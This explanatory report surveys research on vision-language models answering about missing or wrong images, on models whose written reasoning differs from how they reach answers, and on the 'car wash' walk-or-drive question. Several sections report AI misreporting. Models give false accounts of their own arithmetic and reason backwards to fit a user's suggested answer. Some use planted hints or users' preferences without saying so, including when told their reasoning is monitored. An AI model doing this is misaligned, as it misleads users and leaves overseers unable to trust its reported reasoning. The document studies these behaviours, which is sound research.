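A high score without images shows that a model can often infer the answers from the text of the questions, but not that it ignores the images when it has them. A doctor may guess a diagnosis from the patient's history and still examine the scan carefully. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. In their results, GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them, so it must have used some of them. The scores don't show whether it also used the images on questions it could answer without them.

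Changing the image is a better test of whether a model uses it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. An automated judge then decided whether the model had answered as if the image supported the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, did so for 74 per cent of the black images, 38 per cent of the wrong images from the same field and 24 per cent of those from another field. Human checks suggested that the judge overcounts, but the differences are large, and a model that ignored images would have had about the same rate on all three.

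Ahmed and colleagues compared ten fields and found that supplying the image improved models' accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the field.

Newer commercial models also answer questions when the image is blank or wrong. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the same four kinds of image. It reports mirages as a share of all items, including the quarter that had the correct image. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the rate on blank and wrong images, which was 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too high, because the judge checked only whether the model expressed uncertainty, so accurately describing the wrong image would still have counted as a mirage.

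When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, they wrongly accepted only 15 and 24 per cent of the bad images. Both models could usually detect the mismatch, but often didn't mention it unless asked. Similarly, Gemma 2 2B's internal state distinguished invented place names from real ones, but this didn't lead the model to decline.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, for signs that they had ignored an image. Since a model's output can't prove that it ignored an image, they ran each question with and without the image and compared the replies. If the answers matched and the wording was similar, they labelled the reply produced with the image as "mirage-like". If the reply without the image was that the model couldn't answer, they labelled the reply produced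 with the image as "non-mirage".

They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's internal activity when it was given the image. To keep the classifiers from relying on the subject matter, they trained them on pairs of differently worded versions of the same question about the same image, with opposite labels. Classifiers that used the main flow of information through the network were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did better on every benchmark than a classifier given only the words of the reply, though sometimes by very little.

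A different classifier, which used the change in activity between the two runs, reached 97 per cent on VQA-RAD. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the same two runs. For the non-mirage examples, the output without the image always stated that the model couldn't answer.

The labels also don't establish whether the model used the image. A model might guess pneumonia without the X-ray and then find pneumonia on it, and the matching answers would count as a mirage even though the model had used the image. The classifiers may be detecting questions that the model could answer without the image, rather than cases where it ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a proxy and that their evidence is only correlational.

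They also suggest that mirages have two causes. One is **textual bias**, where the model answers from the wording alone. The other is a **spurious image**, where the model's internal state resembles what a real image would have produced, and it answers from that. To separate the two, they measured how much the text of a question raised the log-probability that Ovis gave to the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" On average, it rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD.

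If the wording of VQA-RAD questions makes the right answer less likely, leaked answers are a poor explanation for the mirages on that benchmark. Something like a spurious image might explain them, but this is a hypothesis from Ben-Levi and colleagues, and nobody has yet tested it by altering the model's internal state. The fall in the right answer's likelihood is another reason to suspect that luck inflates mirage scores on VQA-RAD, although Asadi and colleagues tested much larger models.

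### Training a model to report a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how developers train models on images, which uses the same −log p penalty as pretraining. They prove that when the wording of a question nearly settles the answer, the best model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model that uses them. The difference equals the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which is how much the image V reveals about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q.

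If an image completely settles a yes-or-no question but the wording gives no clue, ignoring the image increases the average loss by ln 2, or 0.69, per question. The increase is 0.33 if "yes" is right nine times in ten for questions worded that way, and only 0.06 if it is right 99 times in 100. Training on questions whose wording strongly suggests the answer therefore does little to teach a model to use the image.

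The other part of their explanation is that ordinary training examples always include a relevant image, so the penalty never depends on what the model does without one. They suggest that when the image is missing, the model answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany such a question. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something wrong, which could explain why the imagined scans so often show disease.

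Their experiments support the point about missing examples. Further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45 to 96 per cent. Adding black images, with a refusal as the target answer, eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate above 90 per cent on wrong ones. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77 per cent. The rate fell to 6 per cent only when the training included all the kinds of bad image, and the model then wrongly declined 22 per cent of questions that had the correct image, up from 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the choice of training examples can cause or prevent mirages, at least in this model.

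OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete, including questions whose images had been deleted, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The company then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after deleting all the charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning gave confident answers about the missing images 9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

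The improvement didn't carry over to every test or later model. Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates on Phantom-0 in all the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 tried to answer about 34 per cent of the questions with deleted charts. For GPT-5.2 the rate was 88.8 per cent when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as requiring a single integer, and 54 per cent when the rules were looser.

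OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritised following the output rules over declining to answer. This explanation is plausible, since a reply limited to one integer cannot mention a missing chart. But it can only be part of the cause, because GPT-5.2 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 under the looser rules. In the same document, OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of real conversations, down from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. That category covers many behaviours besides describing missing images, so a model can improve overall while getting worse at this one.

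OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related weakness in a later model. On a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked users for more context much less often than GPT-5.2 did and was worse at asking when information might be missing.

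## Right answers with wrong working: sums, quizzes and proofs

The small language model that outscored radiologists never saw the X-rays it described in its reasons, so those reasons can't have produced its many right answers. A model's stated reasons can also differ from how it reached its answer in sums, exam questions and proofs. The difference is harder to detect there because the model has all the information it needs and could have used it properly.

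A model's "working" can mean three things. It can mean the computation inside the network that produces each token. It can mean the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which can influence the answer without being the only influence on it. Or it can mean the explanation the model gives when someone later asks how it got the answer, which can't have contributed to the answer because it was written afterwards.

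### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two parallel paths, neither of which involves carrying. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and works like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

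When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Nothing in training would force its explanations to match its calculations. The researchers also warn that their technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. They have good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't also do something like carrying.

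### A bag of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found an even less tidy method in four open models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. They examined individual neurons, the smallest computing units of a network, as the models completed sums such as 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

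To check that these rules produce the model's answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it usually fell less on other sums. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer. The researchers then switched off, for each sum, neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

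When Llama 3 8B got a sum wrong, the applicable neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than when it got a sum right, even though there were more of them on average. The models' mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. Some rules also had gaps. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even might fail to respond to 226.

These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model given each digit separately might add differently.

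### Is an unusual method a wrong reason?

Claude's later explanation was false, but its answer of 95 depends, as it should, on the sizes and last digits of the two numbers. If the question had been 36 + 58, the last-digit path would have pointed to a number ending in 4. The method is unusual, but a method doesn't have to be the one taught in school to be right. The method should be judged by whether it also works on sums the model hasn't seen, including sums in unfamiliar forms.

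Some evidence suggests that the method generalises well. The Anthropic researchers found that the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the component helped Claude predict it. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

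In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for other questions about cycles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, concludes from this result that the machinery "can handle any kind of addition".

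In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the same 2,000 sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits, 36.4 per cent for English words, 17.9 per cent for Spanish and 6.8 per cent for Italian. These were base models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they answered without writing any steps, so the gap may be much smaller in a current chatbot.

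For each model, the researchers identified the 1 per cent of units that contributed most to sums in digits, and measured how much those units contributed to each sum in words. The model nearly always got the sum wrong when they contributed little, and was right more often, though far from reliably, when they contributed more. The models seem to have a workable way of adding that they often fail to use when a problem is in words. De Varda and colleagues have no theory of why, and a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success at least as well. Still, their result is a better reason to distrust the arithmetic than its strangeness is, because a school pupil who can add 44 and 22 can also add forty-four and twenty-two.

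### Right answers with faulty steps

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than neurons. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 examples of it from three small open models answering questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (science) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several texts). The table shows the percentage of correct answers that came with flawed steps.

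| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| Combined facts | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

Advani illustrates the problem with a model that is asked for 15 per cent of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2 and that the result is 12. The answer is right, but the working contains two errors. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the second error cancels the first.

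The study's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average score of an example's steps, where a correct step scores 1, a partly flawed step 0.5 and a wrong step 0. An example counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms.

An average treats all steps as equally important. One wrong step in four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one wrong step in five gives 0.8, which passes. A two-step answer with one partly flawed step also scores 0.75. Advani describes the failures as "fundamentally flawed reasoning", but the threshold also flags small slips and can miss a fatal error in a long chain of otherwise correct steps.

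GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the steps. On a sample of 500 steps, their agreement was 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, but the models could all miss the same errors, and the study did not compare their scores with those of human graders. Advani did sort 1,000 flawed steps by hand. With ordinary prompts, 60 per cent were errors of calculation or misapplied facts, 25 per cent were invented information and 14 per cent were invalid inferences.

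Only about a quarter of the examples came from ordinary prompts. For the rest, Advani supplied relevant reference material, asked the model to critique its reasoning, or told it to verify each step. The reference material improved the reasoning steps, especially on HotpotQA. Asking the models to check their reasoning made the steps slightly worse in most cases, possibly because the models invented new justifications while "correcting" themselves.

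The range of 50 to 69 per cent is weak evidence about frontier models. The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, before training that rewards long written reasoning became widespread. Advani warns that the results may not apply even to other small models.

The figure also covers only the steps the models wrote down. As with Claude's sum, the models may have reached some of the answers by a better computation than those steps suggest.

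### Answers that depend on the options

In a multiple-choice test, a model can also use the options to reach the right answer. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), fourteen models answered medical exam questions with the options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and two models that specialise in medicine had the largest drops.

Lucky guesses can explain only part of the fall. A model that could answer 50.9 per cent of the questions without options, and guessed among four options on the rest, would score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or about 63 per cent. The remaining 19 points must have other causes. The models may be able to pick out an answer they couldn't produce unaided, or rule out the alternatives. Some questions also make less sense without their options, and the language model that graded the free-text answers may have rejected acceptable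 ones.

Elimination is a legitimate exam technique, so not all of these answers come from faulty reasoning. But they depend on a list of options, which doctors aren't given when they see a patient.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested whether the models had memorised the questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen many of the questions before. However, their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory is unlikely to account for most of their scores.

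### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment with twelve open models.

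Young gave each model 498 questions without hints, then repeated them with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option for a given question. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times.

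Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The rate was 79.4 per cent for the hint from the stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent for the one from the professor and 35.5 per cent for the one from the model's own supposed earlier answer.

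DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, almost twice its rate in the original. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Disclosure rates depend on the test as much as on the model. On the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 classified them and 82.6 per cent when a procedure searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models.

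Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. A keyword search found signs of the hint in 93 per cent of the relevant reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and often leave out reasons of any kind.

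Young's hints were always wrong, so following them produced wrong answers. If a hint happens to be right, the same behaviour produces a correct answer with misleading working, and the answer still counts as a success in the accuracy score.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine unaided. It worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's steps changed to lead to that one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* calls this "motivated reasoning". On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, a wrong suggestion didn't change the answer, and the researchers could see Claude computing the square root of 64.

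More recent work has moved from exam hints to users' preferences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had returned, such as emails. The clue either summarised the preference directly or was raw material from which the model had to infer it.

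When a model's answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it decided to tailor the answer that way. All 15 models did this less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The average gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

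The exact rates again depend on the judge, but the main pattern held with a second judge from another company. Many AI agents get most of their information through tools, so testing them with hints planted in the user's message probably makes their written reasoning look more complete than it is.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation of an error should predict what would prevent it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to explain mistakes that models make without planted hints. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that generates random numbers. The function takes two inputs, named "max" and "min", picks a random whole number from zero to max minus one, and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9.

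Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, it made the mistake once in 30. The misleading names were evidently a large part of the cause. In a program whose names matched its arithmetic, the same habit would have given a right answer, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. (A later section applies this kind of test to practical advice.)

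Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether looking inside a model helps predict the effect of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, with or without access to one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them.

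This is a reason to be cautious about explanations based only on reading a model's internal state. The addition study has stronger evidence because Anthropic's researchers also changed the internal state and got the predicted change in the answer, as with the year of the journal.

### When the working is the answer

The answer to a proof question is the steps themselves. In a contest where only the final number is marked, a model can get credit for a lucky guess or an unjustified pattern, but a marker who reads the proof will reject both.

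In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and had human experts mark the proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* they reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 per cent of the marks and every other model earned less than 5 per cent. The same generation of models did well in contests that marked only the final answer. But by July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary language.

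Expert marking is slow, so developers often ask a language model to do it. This works only if the model can recognise a bad justification for a correct answer. One of the twelve tests in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) examined this ability. The model had to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation and present it as sound. In a separate prompt, the same model had to judge whether that response combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

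The score is

(agreement − chance)/(1 − chance)

where agreement is the share of cases in which the model confirmed that its response had the intended flaw. With two possible replies, chance is one half. The average over ten models was 0.58, which corresponds to agreement in 79 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as tossing a coin. On a related test, in which the explanation was supposed to omit a necessary step, the average was only −0.08.

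The test can't establish that GPT-4o spots bad reasoning or that GPT-5 doesn't. The consistent reply is always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated a tendency to answer "yes" from real consistency. A low score is also ambiguous, because GPT-5 might have given a sound explanation despite the instruction, then rightly denied that it was flawed. Nobody independently judged the explanations, because the researchers designed the test to work without that step.

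They also compared each model's consistency across all twelve tests with how often it repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of these errors, even after allowing for their medical knowledge. However, the comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict errors on that topic. The result doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a safety check.

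### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a model's judgement by writing the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

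By late 2026, AI systems were solving open mathematical problems and supplying formal proofs that computers could check. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof existed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Earlier that month the company had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts. About 45 per cent came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error in a proof, but Lean's kernel, which checks each step, will reject the step if the error means it no longer follows.

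The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. The definitions can be unexpected. Lean's standard library, for example, defines 1/0 as 0, so a careless translation can give a value to an expression that should be undefined. A statement about all objects with some property is also vacuously true if no such object exists. Lean accepts files with a placeholder where part of a proof is missing, and lets authors add their own axioms. It flags the placeholders and can list every axiom a proof uses, but someone has to check that list.

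The kernel also doesn't check the article that accompanies a proof. A model could attach a faulty account of the main idea to a valid formal proof, much as Claude described carrying the 1, and the theorem would still be true. A mathematician who learned the method from the article would have to find the mistake.

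## The car wash question: why models say walk

In February 2026 people began putting a question to chatbots and sharing the replies. The user says that they want to wash their car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post of 15 February on the social network Mastodon by a user called Kévin, who had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral. All four recommended walking.

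The right answer is to drive, whatever the distance, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The need to bring the car is a **hidden constraint**, an unstated condition that decides which answer is right. The distance of 50 metres is a **salient cue**, a prominent detail that suggests an answer regardless of the constraint.

The typical wrong reply points out that walking 50 metres takes less than a minute, saves fuel and is better for the environment. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reprints a chatbot reply that gives difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. Most of this would be good advice for a short trip that didn't require the car, such as going out for coffee.

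### Fifty-three models

The largest test of the question came from Opper, a company that sells developers access to many models through one gateway. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Opper's Wunderlich, describes asking each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive".

Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right sometimes, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. General ability predicts these results poorly, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model and GPT-5.2 failed all ten times.

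Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer, to drive, on the first run, but for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. All ten repeat runs produced the same argument, but the answer each time was to walk.

Wunderlich writes that the correct answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten failures each are too few to show that, because a model that was right a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. One of the 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5, later answered correctly 17 times out of 20 when a researcher changed the instructions. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for giving models examples and background information, as its post recommends.

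Newer models do better on this question. Opper now runs a public site where models answer users' questions independently and without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), as Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable*. Opper's *I want to wash my car* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 had all chosen to drive by early September 2026.

Each of those models answered only once, and earlier polls show that a single answer can be unreliable. In one Opper poll from May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 chose to drive and GPT-5.5 chose to walk. In another Opper poll, a different user asked in different words about a car wash 200 metres away, and all three models gave the opposite answer. The question was also famous by then, so the newer models may have trained on discussions of it, a doubt that also applied to retests of GPT-3's best-known mistakes.

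### Ten thousand people

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, ask 10,000 people the question. They had the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs.

Wunderlich compares the human figure with GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the human figure is the share of people who were right on a single attempt, while GPT-5's measures how consistently one model answered. A person who chose "walk" once might get the question right on every later attempt.

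The survey also gives little evidence of what people would do with a real dirty car. Rapidata puts its questions to people in mobile apps as an alternative to watching an advert, so they gain nothing by answering correctly. Random clicking is unlikely to explain all the "walk" answers. Even if everyone who paid attention chose to drive, 57 per cent of the sample would have had to click at random to bring the share choosing to drive down to 71.5 per cent. Hasty reading is more plausible, because someone who notices only the short distance will reliably choose to walk. Nobody asked the participants for their reasons, so the survey can't distinguish haste from a different interpretation of the question.

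### Is the question ambiguous?

Some critics think the question can reasonably be read another way. It doesn't say where the car is, so the car could already be at the car wash. People also tend to assume that a question is sincere. If driving were obviously necessary, nobody would need to ask, so a cooperative listener might look for circumstances in which walking makes sense.

A few of the wrong answers make sense if the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking there and then driving the car through it. But most of the answers don't fit this reading. Some recommend walking to save fuel, which makes sense only if the user would otherwise drive the car there. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll from May, Gemini 3.5 Flash even recommended walking because the user could then use the car wash without having to move the car.

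A better test is to tell the model where the car is. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Jo asked about a car wash 100 metres away and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The model never recommended driving when the prompt only told it to act as an expert adviser. It recommended driving six times out of 20 when the prompt added that the user, Sarah, was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway.

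The added facts helped much more when a hobbyist repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In *The Car Wash Problem*, a forum post written partly by the model itself, Wang reports that correct answers rose from 5 to 16 out of 20. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the failures, but details about a Honda in a driveway also draw attention to the car, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had misunderstood where the car was. Sonnet 4.5 still got 14 out of 20 answers wrong after the added facts removed the ambiguity.

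### Changing the distance

If ambiguity isn't the main cause, the obvious suspect is the short distance. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. That let them read the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word. Their score is the **log-odds**, the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

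s = ln p(WALK) − ln p(DRIVE) = ln [p(WALK)/p(DRIVE)]

A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, and a positive score means WALK is more likely. At 2.2, WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE, and at −2.4, DRIVE is about eleven times as likely as WALK. Because the score is a log-odds, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, and the highest corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six, with an average score of −2.4.

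Li and colleagues then repeated the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop at each distance. The coffee shop curve should start above zero (walk) and fall below it (drive) as the trip gets longer. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance, so if the hidden constraint determined the answer, the curve would be a flat line below zero.

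In every model, the car wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee curve, but was lower. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The table gives the scores at 10 metres, the average gap between the curves, and the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average gap | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
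|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The models behave roughly as if they started with a score for walking that distance and then lowered it because the errand involves a car. For six of them, the reduction is too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances. Qwen3-32B still favours walking when the car wash is a kilometre away.

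GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash question right because its preference for WALK is weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it makes WALK only about two and a half times as likely as DRIVE. A shift toward DRIVE about as large as Qwen3.5-27B's is then enough to make DRIVE more likely at every distance.

Li and colleagues call the gap "roughly constant", but that overstates its consistency for some models. For Qwen3-8B, the gap is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages only 4.9. A flat line is also a very strict standard. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to the user needing to take the car, and a small one to the user only wanting to book an appointment. It would reasonably favour driving more strongly as the distance grew, so its curve would slope even though the constraint decided its answer. The slope alone therefore doesn't prove that GPT-OSS-120B was right by luck. This explanation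 doesn't work for the other six models, because they favour walking outright at short distances.

A forced one-word answer may also not represent a model's normal replies well. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres, which it would presumably not recommend if it could reason first. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that succeeded here, was right only once in ten attempts in Opper's run. Qwen3-14B strongly favoured walking here, but in Wang's test, with written reasoning switched on and no added instructions, it recommended driving 15 times out of 20. The experiment shows what influences a model's immediate answer, which written reasoning can still change.

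The researchers also tried replacing parts of the question. Blanking out the distance, making it vague or changing it to 100 kilometres moved every model towards driving. Making the same kinds of changes to the goal of washing the car usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The researchers treat this as rough evidence because the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words.

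Other cues were easier to resist. In another experiment, six of the models could choose a cheaper business that didn't offer the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the constraint, but this time the constraint subtracted enough for five of the six models to make the right choice at every price.

### The constraints that models miss

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts. In 142 of them, a hidden constraint rules out the option that a salient cue suggests. The rest include versions without the constraint and versions with stronger or weaker cues. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of fourteen models and used one of those models, Qwen3-32B, to grade the answers. Two people regraded 300 responses and agreed with its grades about 90 per cent of the time.

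The constraints fall into five families. The table shows average accuracy when the constraint applied.

| Family | Example of the constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

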